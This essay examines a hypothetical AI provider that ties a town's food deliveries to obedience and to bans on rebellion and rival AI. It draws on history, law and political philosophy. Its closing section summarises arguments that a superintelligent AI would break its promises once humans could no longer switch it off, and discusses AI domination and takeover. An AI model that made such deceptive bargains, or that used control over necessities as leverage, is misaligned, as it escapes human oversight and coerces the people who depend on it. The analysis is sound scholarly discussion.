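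Venezuelan officials have denied that politics affected who got food. Curaçao Chronicle's *Delcy Rodríguez Condemns Political Pressure Through Food* reports that Human Rights Watch collected complaints from people who said they had been left out, but it could not tell how common this was. Prado (2026), in *Delcy pidió en Roma lo que el chavismo negó con los CLAP*, quotes Susana Raffalli recalling that local delivery plans referred to residents as "voters". In June 2026, El Carabobeño's *Fin del CLAP dejó a jefes de calle sin el chantaje* (2026) described the CLAP food scheme as finished in practice because the food had stopped coming. Yet La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez activa plan "Venezuela Alimenta" para alcanzar el hambre cero* (2026) reports that in October the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, ordered the scheme's extension to four million families. Twelve days earlier, she had told a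 United Nations food forum that food should never be an instrument of political pressure.

### Company shops and paupers' votes

Private employers have held similar power. In many American coal towns around 1900, the mining company owned the houses and the main store and advanced wages in scrip, tokens accepted at that store. A miner who went on strike could lose his home as well as his pay. In May 1920, detectives working for a coal company evicted union families in Matewan, West Virginia, and ten people died in the gunfight that followed.

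Permanent debt to the company shop was less common among miners than popular accounts suggest. The economic historian Price Fishback found that company shops often charged about the same as independent shops nearby, and that miners usually received part of their pay in cash. Mines competed for workers, so a miner who disliked one company's terms could often move to another. Strikers who were evicted could move into union tents. Companies had the most power where miners could neither change employers nor get shelter from a union.

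Britain took the vote away from some people who received poor relief, rather than trying to influence how they voted as Stokes's parties did, so it had no need to watch them. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many more men, but it disqualified borough voters who had received parish relief in the past year. A labourer who took relief in a hard winter therefore lost his vote for the Parliament that made the poor laws. Parliament exempted purely medical relief in 1885 and abolished the rule in 1918. The town's provider could do the same by letting only households that paid for their deliveries vote on how the machines were run, which would exclude nearly everyone.

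### Programmes that pay opponents too

Some large programmes give the people who run them very little leverage. Since 1982, Alaska has paid an equal yearly dividend to nearly every resident from a fund built on oil revenue. Applicants must have lived in the state for a full calendar year, and some people with criminal convictions are excluded, but political views don't affect eligibility. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The cut applied to his supporters and opponents alike, and a candidate who promised larger payments won the next election for governor. The dividend is too small to live on, so Alaska's experience doesn't show how a government would behave if people depended on it for food.

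Mexico first gave officials discretion over anti-poverty benefits, then adopted rules for distributing them. Under Pronasol, a programme of the early 1990s, targeted benefits were about 50% more likely to go to districts the governing party controlled than to contested ones, according to research that Rodríguez cites. Its successor, Progresa, which began in 1997, selected poor households by a formula and paid the money to mothers. Brazil's Bolsa Família, which followed in 2003, let families draw federal money with a bank card, so local mayors could not withhold it.

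Both schemes had conduct conditions, mainly school attendance and health checks. But the conditions were public, applied to every recipient, and required nothing that would help a politician, so a mother who campaigned against the mayor could still meet them.

Bolsa Família seems to have weakened patronage. Anderson Frey found in *Cash Transfers, Clientelism, and Political Enfranchisement* (2019) that wider coverage reduced sitting mayors' electoral advantage and support for parties that relied on handouts. Gustavo Bobonis and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), which reports an experiment that built water cisterns for randomly chosen households in Brazil's dry north-east. Families who got a cistern asked local politicians for fewer private favours and were less likely to vote for the sitting mayor. They depended less on politicians because they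 no longer had to ask for help in every drought.

Rule-based programmes may still win votes for the government that introduces them. Ana De La O concluded that Progresa did, but Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera reanalysed the evidence and found no such effect. Even if De La O was right, a recipient who votes out of gratitude is in a much better position than one who votes to keep her food.

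### Do generous oil states buy obedience?

Oil-rich governments resemble a provider that doesn't need people's work. According to the theory of the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue has little need to tax its citizens and so little need to give them a say. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, extend this to AI and argue that a state that earned most of its revenue from taxing AI would lose its incentive to look after people. They support the comparison with the claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have been quite generous without needing people's taxes, and have long given their citizens free health care, free schooling and many public jobs.

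Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps authoritarian rulers in power. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that this might reflect other differences between countries. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of a resource depends heavily on who controls the income. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since.

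State benefits had mixed effects on dissent in Kuwait. In January 2011 its ruler announced a grant of 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, for every citizen and more than a year of free basic food. That November, protesters stormed the parliament, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. People who received free food without conduct conditions evidently felt able to protest. But in 2014 the government revoked the citizenship of several critics, and with it their entitlement to state benefits, so the citizenship requirement became a way to punish conduct.

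### What would automation change?

The table compares several of these cases on the features that gave the provider leverage.

| Case | Could the provider see the relevant conduct? | Could it cut off one person at will? | Did people have other sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine food bags | Partly, through neighbours | Yes | Usually |
| Venezuelan food boxes | Partly, through neighbours and cards | Often | Few, for poor families |
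| North Korean rations | Yes, through the workplace | Largely | Hardly any before the famine |
| American coal towns | Yes, strikes were public | Often | Other mines and union aid |
| Alaska dividend | Politics played no part | No | Yes, mainly wages |
| Bolsa Família | School and clinic attendance | Only under public rules | Some |

The two groups differ most clearly in how much discretion officials had. Brazil's government knew a good deal about poor families, but a mayor could not use that knowledge to stop a payment. The comparison is only suggestive, since Alaska and Brazil also had working courts and competitive elections. Elections alone don't explain the difference, though, because Argentina also held them, and research that Rodríguez cites found that threats to withdraw benefits were common in Hungary's 2014 election.

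Better monitoring would increase a provider's leverage less than proportionally. In the earlier example, catching every defector instead of one in ten less than doubled the party's influence. The frequency of deliveries could matter as much. The town's vans come every week, so next week's food is worth almost as much to a resident as today's. If β rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a provider that catches only one breach in ten has leverage of about 9.1 out of a possible 10.

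Automation would have a bigger effect on how many people a provider needs. Maisanta could hurt signers only if managers looked them up and acted on what they saw. A town of ten thousand people, with four to a household, would need about 167 organisers at one for every 15 families. Some would steal food or favour their friends, but others would warn a neighbour or leave a box for a family on the wrong list. An automated provider would need none of them and could cut off a household by changing one entry in a database.

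Software can also remove discretion. A van can deliver to every address on a public list without any data on how residents voted, and a provider could design its system so that no single official or program could remove an address. Whether residents could trust the provider to keep that design depends on institutional safeguards. Automated delivery doesn't have to eliminate other suppliers, and cheap machines might make it easier for a second supplier to start up, unless the first has forbidden it.

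## Could a provider forbid rebellion or rival AI?

A provider that controls people's food might still have good reasons for some of its rules. An attack on the town's water plant would hurt everyone who drinks from it, and a badly built AI system could do damage far beyond the town. But a good reason for one of the three terms doesn't justify the other two. Each term also makes hunger the penalty for breaking a rule, and someone could accept the rule while rejecting the penalty.

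### Obeying instructions

The best case for general obedience is that nobody can write rules for every emergency. Suppose a dam above the town is about to fail, and the provider, which monitors every road and river gauge, tells each household which way to drive. If people stop to argue, the roads will jam and some people will drown.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a version of this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that one party normally has legitimate authority over another person if following its directives helps that person do what they already have reason to do better than their own judgement would. A resident fleeing a flood already has reason to take a safe road. If the provider picks a safe road 99 times in 100 and she would do so 80 times in 100, following its directions cuts her risk of taking an unsafe road from 20% to 1%. An AI system that knew far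 more than people about medicine and machinery might pass Raz's test on many subjects.

But passing the test on one subject gives a provider no authority on other subjects. A provider that knows the roads may know nothing useful about how she should worship. Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The provider's advice is least trustworthy on whether she should criticise it, because its interests are at stake.

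So the argument from emergencies supports temporary orders about floods and epidemics, which are a small part of what the notice covers. Even then, the threat of hunger adds little, since a person who ignores a collapsing dam is unlikely to be swayed by the risk of losing food next week. The threat could also do harm when an order is wrong. A resident who has just seen a bridge fall on the recommended route should turn round and warn everybody, and she is less likely to do that if her family could lose its food because she disobeyed.

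### What counts as rebellion?

Ten thousand people depend on the town's machines, and most of them would have no say in a decision to attack those machines. That is a strong reason to forbid sabotage, even if the provider is a tyrant. But "rebel" could cover much more than sabotage.

| Conduct | Risk to other people's supplies | Could a fair rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing up the water plant | Severe | Yes |
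| Technicians walking out of the water plant | Possibly severe | Yes, if they have another way to settle the dispute |
| Blocking a depot gate for an afternoon | Usually small | It could limit the time and place |
| Refusing an instruction together | Usually none | Only if the instruction itself protects people from serious harm |
| Campaigning to replace the provider | None, if the handover is orderly | No |

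Strikes are the hardest of these cases. The supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization accept that a government may ban strikes in services whose interruption would endanger people's lives, safety or health, including water supply. In return, they expect workers to get something like quick and impartial arbitration. By that standard, the provider could forbid the fifty technicians at its water plant to strike, but only if it accepted an outsider's ruling on their complaints.

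A ban that covers only violence may still leave residents with no effective way to resist. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that about 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They think nonviolent campaigns do better largely because more people join them, and because officials and soldiers then stop cooperating with the ruler. An automated provider has hardly any officials or soldiers to lose, so it could permit peaceful protest because protest would achieve nothing. The ban on violence is much easier to defend if residents have a peaceful way to remove the provider.

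### Locke on resistance

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that rulers hold power on trust, to protect people's lives, liberty and possessions. Rulers who try to subject people to arbitrary power break that trust, and the people may then resist and set up a new government. Locke took "rebellion" to mean bringing back a state of war, so he considered a ruler who uses force without right to be the real rebel.

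Critics feared that this would encourage constant revolts, because Locke left it to the people to judge whether their rulers had broken the trust. He answered that people put up with a great deal and rebel only after "a long train of abuses". He also ruled out force where the law could help. In his example, a traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his purse at sword point, because there is no time to go to court, but may not kill a man who refuses to return a much larger sum, because a court can recover it.

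A resident whose deliveries stop by mistake should therefore appeal first, if a court has the power to make the provider resume them. Locke's restriction protects the provider much less if the judges depend on it for their own food. Even then, the resident couldn't justify poisoning the water supply, because that would harm neighbours who have done nothing to her, and her right to resist is only against the provider.

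Locke also considered people who control food. He wrote that nobody may justly "make use of another's necessity, to force him to become his vassal", and compared this to holding a dagger at someone's throat. He thought a person in extreme want with no other way to live has a right to some of what others can spare.

The provider could quote the next section of the same work, where Locke allowed that a landowner's authority over a beggar might come from the consent of the poor man, "who preferred being his subject to starving". But Locke added that the landowner gains no more power than the poor man agreed to. Elsewhere he denied that anyone can consent to another person's absolute power, since nobody has that much power over their own life to give away. A household might therefore bind itself to some definite service in return for food, but it could not bind itself to obey whatever the provider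 later ordered.

### Does a provider that nobody authorised deserve obedience?

Philosophers have offered several reasons for obeying a state, and most of them apply poorly to a provider that nobody chose. One reason is consent. Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. By the same reasoning, the provider could say that every household that eats its food has consented. David Hume gave the classic reply to Locke's argument in 1748, when he compared it to saying that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's rule by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

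Fairness is another reason. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. If the town's households ration water during a drought, a resident who secretly fills a swimming pool wrongs the others. But residents owe this duty to their neighbours, who have restrained themselves, and the provider has accepted no such limits.

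John Rawls's view is more helpful to the provider because it doesn't require consent. He held that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to them. A delivery system that feeds everybody fairly might deserve that support, whoever built it. Still, an institution whose operator sets every term and hears no appeals is hardly just. People can also support the deliveries without supporting whoever currently runs them, just as a patient can want a hospital to stay open and its director to leave.

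All three reasons would apply much better to a system that its residents owned together and could vote to change. The residents could then fairly forbid an armed takeover, as ordinary democracies do.

### One unsafe system

The ban on rival AI has the strongest safety argument. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that machines far more intelligent than people might help someone discover a cheap, easily built weapon that could destroy humanity. Preventing that could require extreme forms of surveillance and international agreement. The possibilities they mention include central control of the dangerous technology and monitoring to catch anyone about to use it destructively.

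Suppose 100 groups each build a powerful system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With only ten groups, the combined risk would be about 10%. Each group might think a 1% risk worth taking, because the group would keep most of the gains while everyone shared the loss. These numbers are invented, but if the real risks were similar, even residents who hated the provider would have reason to want a limit on who builds such systems.

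The provider's own systems carry risks too. If it built a new system every year with the same 1% risk, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would also be about 10%. A ban that applied only to residents would not reduce that risk.

"Rival" is also the wrong word for a safety rule. A program that runs a few greenhouses would compete with the provider's deliveries without endangering anyone, while a system that designs new diseases would be dangerous even if the provider's closest ally built it. A ban meant for safety would specify what a system must not be able to do, whereas a ban on anything that could replace the provider's deliveries protects the provider's monopoly.

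That monopoly has a drawback even when the safety concern is real, because it ends the competition that restrains a selfish AI in Thompson's model. The town would then need another restraint on the provider, such as an outside regulator that controls its terms. The town could also license a second supplier whose systems have passed inspection.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have already tried to limit a dangerous technology while sharing its benefits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to sharing it. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

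*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, or North Korea, which signed and later left, from building nuclear arsenals.

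A similar bargain in the town would forbid dangerous systems while guaranteeing residents the right to own farm machines and medical software. Residents would get something new in exchange for their restraint, whereas under the notice they only keep the food they were already getting. Countries can also leave the NPT on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, but a household that withdrew from the provider's terms would lose its food.

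The NPT is a less comfortable precedent in one respect, because it lets five countries keep the weapons it forbids to everyone else. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) observes that this lasting inequality has become more contentious over time. The draft AI treaty avoids this inequality by requiring all parties, including the countries closest to building superintelligence, to prevent its development within their borders.

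### Oil for North Korea

The United States made a more direct exchange with North Korea in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium-based nuclear programme, and the United States promised to arrange two reactors of a type less useful for making weapons. North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the deliveries were 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996. An international body called KEDO organised them, and the American contribution came to more than $400 million.

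The arrangement collapsed in 2002. In October, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korean officials disputed this account, telling a visiting journalist that they had claimed only to be "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons. KEDO suspended the oil shipments starting in December. Kerr (2002), in *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*, reports that North Korea blamed the United States for breaking the agreement. It had some grounds for complaint, since the first reactor was due in 2003 and nobody expected it before 2008.

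North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the frozen facilities, and international inspectors left at the end of the month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The exchange had some success, freezing the plutonium programme for eight years. But once the oil stopped, North Korea had less to lose by ending the freeze. A provider that cut off a suspected builder of rival AI would have the same problem the following week, because it would have no more deliveries to withhold.

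The American government treated food somewhat differently from oil. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2012) shows that American food aid fell from 207,000 tons in 2002 to about 40,000 in 2003, then rose to 110,000 in 2004, after the oil shipments had ended. In February 2012 the two countries announced another pair of steps on the same day. North Korea would pause its nuclear and long-range missile tests, and the United States would send 240,000 tons of food, mainly for young children and pregnant women. Weeks later North Korea announced a satellite launch, and the United States suspended the food aid.

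Nobody had denied that the oil was part of a bargain, but American officials denied that they were using food as a bargaining chip. A State Department spokeswoman said the United States did not link humanitarian aid to other policy issues, according to Devex's *Planned satellite launch imperils US food aid to Pyongyang*. Officials argued that a government that broke its promise about rockets could not be trusted to let monitors see who received the food. That worry was reasonable, since there were many reports of officials and others diverting earlier aid, but children still went without the food because of a rocket.

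### Sharing AI with countries that accept limits

Several proposals would apply the nuclear bargain to AI. Leading countries could share computing power, access to advanced systems or some of the profits with countries that follow safety rules. Dennis and colleagues explain that a country might then gain more from its share than from joining a dangerous race. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version in which an international body certifies countries that meet its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

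These conditions are related to the benefit. A country that won't say what it does with advanced chips loses access to them, but its people can still eat. The benefit could become a necessity later, though. If a country's hospitals come to rely on a foreign AI system for diagnosis, switching it off would deprive patients of medical care. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading countries could exploit this dependence to force policy changes. They could also restrict trade that would otherwise have happened, then present lifting the restrictions as a favour.

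The report says that a condition such as a ban on developing competing models might stop a country from building its own technology. It proposes remedies, including ways to hold the leading countries to their promises. A provider in the town would need to make similarly binding commitments, because it could demand more for continued access as residents relied more on shared AI.

### Who decides whether the danger is real?

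The provider would gain from exaggerating the dangers of rival AI, so it is a poor judge of them. Locke gave a related reason for having government, which is that people are biased when they judge their own cases.

How a ban ends needs as much thought as how it begins. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. An AI agreement might need such conditions, because permanent limits could mean giving up large benefits. Finke notes that companies would try to meet the conditions without making AI safer, while other parties might work to keep the limits after the danger had passed. The town's provider would be one of the parties that might try to keep them.

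Finke recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation set up at the start to work out when development could safely continue. The town could similarly let the ban expire after two years unless outside inspectors renewed it. Those inspectors would need access to the provider's systems as well as the residents', and would have to look for secret projects, a problem that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises for governments.

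A clever provider might object that no human inspector could understand the danger of a resident's AI system. It could be right, and Finke accepts that the most accurate test of safety may be hard for anyone to verify. But if inspectors can't tell whether the resident's system is safe, they can't tell whether the provider's is either, so the uncertainty is a reason for caution about both.

### What AI companies already forbid

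Some AI companies already restrict competition in their terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its agreement for business customers has a similar rule with a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are broader and bar people from using its services "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training AI models. Its *K12 terms*, for schools, also forbid customers to use the services to build a competing product or train competing models.

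These clauses are much narrower than the town's ban because they restrict only what customers do with each company's service. A customer who builds a model some other way breaks neither company's rule. The companies can also give a commercial reason for the clauses, since a competitor could otherwise use an expensive model's answers to train a cheap copy. A customer who loses an account can still buy groceries and may be able to use another company's AI. OpenAI also lets people appeal if they think it closed their account by mistake.

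The difference could shrink. If developing a good AI system required help from another AI system, and every supplier had the same clause, the clauses together would work much like a general ban on new competitors. And if people ordered their food and medicine through an AI account, closing the account for a breach could cut them off from both. A company could prevent this by keeping essential orders separate, so that someone banned from using its model for research could still order insulin.

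### Forbidding something without starving people

Even a justified ban doesn't settle how to punish people who break it. Societies still feed people they imprison for murder, for example. The United Nations adopted its current minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners, the Nelson Mandela Rules, in 2015. They don't bind states as a treaty does, but under them a prison must give every prisoner nutritious food at the usual hours and drinking water whenever they need it. It may not cut a prisoner's food or water as a punishment.

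The Mandela Rules still allow prisons to keep order. Staff can punish misconduct, but only under rules that already define the offence and the possible penalties. The prison must promptly tell prisoners what they are accused of, give them time to prepare a defence and let them ask a court to review the punishment. The penalty must be proportionate, and nobody may be punished twice for the same act.

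The state has to feed prisoners because it has locked them up and they can't find food elsewhere. The town's residents are in a similar position, since they have no other food supply and the ban on rival AI helps keep it that way. It would therefore be a weak objection for the provider to say that prisoners are a special case, though a supermarket that bans a shoplifter could reasonably say so, because the shoplifter can buy food elsewhere.

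It might also point out that many people would rather go hungry for two days than spend a year in prison, so a rule against cutting off food could lead to harsher punishments. But a court could punish a minor breach with a fine, community work or a temporary loss of luxury goods. For a serious breach, prison at least has a fixed term and provides meals, while the notice sets no limit on how long a household would go without food.

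### If food is the only sanction

A provider that has no police or prisons and only runs delivery vans could argue that stopping deliveries is its only peaceful way to enforce the ban, and that letting a household go hungry is better than letting a town die. This argument deserves a serious answer, because a strict rule against cutting off food would be hard to defend if doing so were the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

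It is unlikely to be the only way to stop a rival AI, because powerful AI needs equipment and electricity, which a provider or a government can control directly. Finke mentions data centres that use around a gigawatt. If the town's 2,500 households each used an average of 1.2 kilowatts, roughly what an American home uses, they would need 3 megawatts in total, so one such data centre would draw more than 300 times as much. The electricity company could refuse to connect the data centre without cutting off any households.

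Future systems might need far less power, which would make a project easier to hide in a garage. Cutting off the builder's food would still be a bad way to stop it. A builder with a month's supply of tinned food could finish a dangerous system before the threat had much effect, and someone willing to risk everybody's life may not care about losing deliveries. Withholding food would also harm the builder's children, even though nobody has to break down a door. If the danger is immediate, an authorised team should seize the computers. That involves force, but it stops the project at once and doesn't starve the household.

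A provider that cannot lawfully seize equipment should give its evidence to a court or government that can. If neither exists because the provider replaced them, the provider caused the lack of other sanctions that it now uses as an excuse. The case is harder if they collapsed for another reason. Residents could then set up their own enforcement body, and the provider could help by continuing to feed its members, whatever they decide.

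### Punishing a whole street

Food and water are also difficult to withhold from only one person. If one member of a household of four builds a forbidden system, stopping the family's deliveries punishes the other three too. If one water pipe serves a street of 15 such households, shutting it off punishes 59 others. Switching off the town's water plant would punish 9,999 others.

A provider might choose collective punishment because it can work. Neighbours notice strange deliveries and late-night noise, and if they will all go thirsty, they have a strong reason to find the builder. But they also have a reason to accuse somebody quickly, whether or not the accusation is true. A man with few friends and an unusual but harmless hobby could be in trouble.

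The Mandela Rules ban collective punishment of prisoners and forbid prisons from employing inmates in disciplinary roles. The Fourth Geneva Convention bans collective penalties against civilians under enemy control in wartime. It would be strange to give the town's residents less protection than prisoners or civilians under enemy control.

Withholding just the offender's portion from a family's delivery would help only a little, because parents would probably give up their own food before letting a child go hungry, and a teenager might do the same for a parent. If a court finds that someone has built a dangerous system, it can confiscate the equipment and sentence that person while the provider continues to feed the whole family, sending the offender's portion to the prison if necessary.

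## What if the provider could attach conditions but promises not to?

Suppose the town's provider withdraws its notice. It apologises, delivers to every household again and promises never to make food depend on conduct. It keeps its word for ten years, even when residents criticise it and hold meetings. But the provider could still stop any household's deliveries tomorrow, and nobody could make it start them again.

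### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that these residents are still not free. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave with an indulgent owner was still a slave, because he did as he liked only while the owner let him. Pettit's own account has three parts:

- An agent **interferes** in someone's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misleading the person about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things.
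- An agent **dominates a choice** if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will, even if it never does.
- An agent **dominates a person** when this power extends to the basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating and moving house.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire an employee for her political views but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak, but only with the employer's permission. The provider has the same power over the whole town, because it could cut off anyone's food for expressing any opinion.

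Pettit thinks people have enough protection, even if it is imperfect, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A rich man may pass this "eyeball test" without any law to restrain him if his neighbours would shun him for bullying them, but a provider that nobody can shame, sue or replace fails it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied Pettit's account to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks that making a superintelligence friendly, as many researchers who worry about it hope to do, would not solve the main problem, because a pet can roam the house only while its owner allows it. For power to be compatible with freedom, the people under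 it must be able to contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds that power. A superintelligence might listen patiently to every complaint, but people who remained unconvinced could not stop it.

Sparrow also expects people to work to please the AI, much as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed. In the town, a shopkeeper might praise the provider at a public meeting although nobody had asked her to. A couple might put off starting a newspaper until they had a month's food in the cupboard. Residents would suffer these harms even if the provider never broke its promise, so ten years of keeping it don't fully answer the complaint. Residents who trusted the promise completely would not behave like this, but Pettit would say the provider still dominated them, since a person can be under someone's power without noticing.

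### Is a bare possibility enough?

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks Pettit is wrong to focus on domination. As Pettit reports the objection, people who fear domination worry about being treated badly in an imaginary world, when they should attend to what happens in this one. Kolodny objects instead to inferiority, in which one person stands below another in a hierarchy and the relationship shows it, for example because the stronger person uses or welcomes the power or the weaker one submits to it. He finds such relationships less objectionable when they are brief, narrow in scope or easy to leave.

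The provider's power over food is none of these, but Kolodny would not necessarily side with the residents, because he holds that only individual human beings can be one another's superiors and inferiors. He considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. By that reasoning, residents could complain about the executives who control a company but not about the company itself, and presumably not about an AI system acting for itself. This seems too narrow, because a diabetic who depends on the provider's goodwill for insulin is in the same danger whoever runs the provider. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in its own way, though he thinks inferiority is more clearly objectionable.

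Pettit answers the charge about imaginary worlds by distinguishing power that someone might acquire from power that someone already has. A stranger might one day buy every road into the town, but no one has done so, and the residents should worry about it only as much as it is likely. The provider can already stop the vans, and that power is a fact about the actual world even if the provider never uses it.

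Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's test would make everybody unfree. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, none strong enough to interfere with him alone, although any two could together. Simpson thinks the slave still lives by their joint permission. But everyone lives among neighbours who could gang up on them, and the only people who could protect them are other neighbours, who could gang up too. Pettit can't easily deny that such loose groups have power, because he relies on the people's ability to resist a bad government together. So either the people cannot check the government, or they dominate each of their own members.

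Pettit replies that a group has a power over someone only if its members know they could use it together. He and Frank Lovett add in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that they also want interference to be as improbable as possible, so their view takes probability into account. Ingham and Lovett (2019) try to escape Simpson's dilemma by reinterpreting domination. The argument gives a single provider little help whoever wins it, because Simpson's difficulty comes from people who would first have to act together, and the provider can stop a van without anyone's agreement.

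Other critics think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community. He could rule it, but he dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks it absurd to say that the giant makes his neighbours unfree when there is almost no chance that he will bother them. A provider that sincerely had no interest in how people behaved would be like this giant, except that it would also supply their basic needs.

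The chance of the provider attaching conditions would have to stay low for a long time. If it were 1 in 1,000 each year, a resident would have about a 5% chance of facing conditions at some point in 50 years. At 1 in 100 a year, that chance would be about 40%.

It also matters why the chance is low. Residents could reduce it by flattering the provider, but Pettit objects that nobody becomes free by ingratiating themselves with the powerful. Kramer and his ally Ian Carter reply well that the flatterer is less free on their account too, because she cannot both speak her mind and be confident of eating. Both sides therefore agree that a resident who has to be careful is less free, and disagree only about one who really has nothing to fear. It would be very hard to show a resident that she has nothing to fear when the provider is much cleverer than anyone checking it.

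### An AI that cannot want to

A provider might go beyond a promise and claim that it cannot want to attach conditions. Sparrow argues that an AI that merely never wants to interfere still dominates people, because it could interfere if it wanted to, but that human freedom might survive if the AI's design makes it impossible for it ever to want to.

Pettit makes a similar distinction for people. According to Simpson, Pettit does not count goodwill or moral conviction as a check on power, because a person can act against either. A psychological block that leaves someone unable to act, such as a phobia, would count. By this standard, the provider would have to be as unable to cut off a family's food as a man with a severe fear of heights is to walk along a ledge.

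Sparrow isn't sure that a system with hardwired limits on its desires would still be an agent, and he doubts that people could impose those limits on a superintelligence. Even with fixed motives, the machine's idea of what is good for people might drift away from their own.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) answers the doubt about agency by pointing out that most people cannot form a wish to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. The worry about fixed motives is more serious, though less so for food than for human interests in general. An instruction to deliver the standard box to every address, whatever anyone there has said or done, leaves less room for misunderstanding than an instruction to do what is best for humanity. It would still need exceptions for allergies and empty houses, and conditions could be added through any of these exceptions.

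Luck also questions whether people should want complete freedom from a good AI. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one, before it can attack them. An AI that can never act against human wishes would have to allow this, but a friendly AI that can act against them would intervene. Luck prefers the second AI, although it dominates people. He compares it to a parent, who needs some unchecked power over a child to care for them properly.

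This may justify a power to stop atrocities, but that is different from a power over everyone's food. The provider could give up the ability to remove a household from the delivery list and still be able to block an attack on the water plant. Luck is also not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

### Would it keep its word?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss such promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that cares nothing for people but is still weak enough for them to switch off. It offers a deal, under which they let it grow into a superintelligence and it later spends a good part of its resources on a wonderful future for them. Their argument that people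 should refuse runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI will keep a promise only if it values keeping promises or gains something by it.
2. Human honour is an odd product of evolution. A good reputation pays in the long run, and a dislike of cheating was an easy way for evolution to secure one. Training an AI is unlikely to produce the same instinct.
3. Once the AI is a superintelligence, people can't punish it and it needs no further deals with them, so it gains nothing by paying.
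4. So it won't pay.

Even human honour, they add, has often failed when one side became much stronger. European settlers broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives Cincinnatus as a counterexample. Rome made him dictator for up to six months in 458 BC, and he dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he was only one man, living among people who expected him to go and could make his life difficult if he stayed.

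Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI offered a promise that bound it, people could not tell that promise from a false one. They compare the problem to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should take the deal only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. But if the salesman can see that this buyer knows nothing about engines, he brings out a broken one. Residents would have the same trouble if the provider asked them to close their last farms, worth 8 a week, in return for unconditional deliveries worth 10. They would lose heavily if the promise was false, and the provider would know how little they could check.

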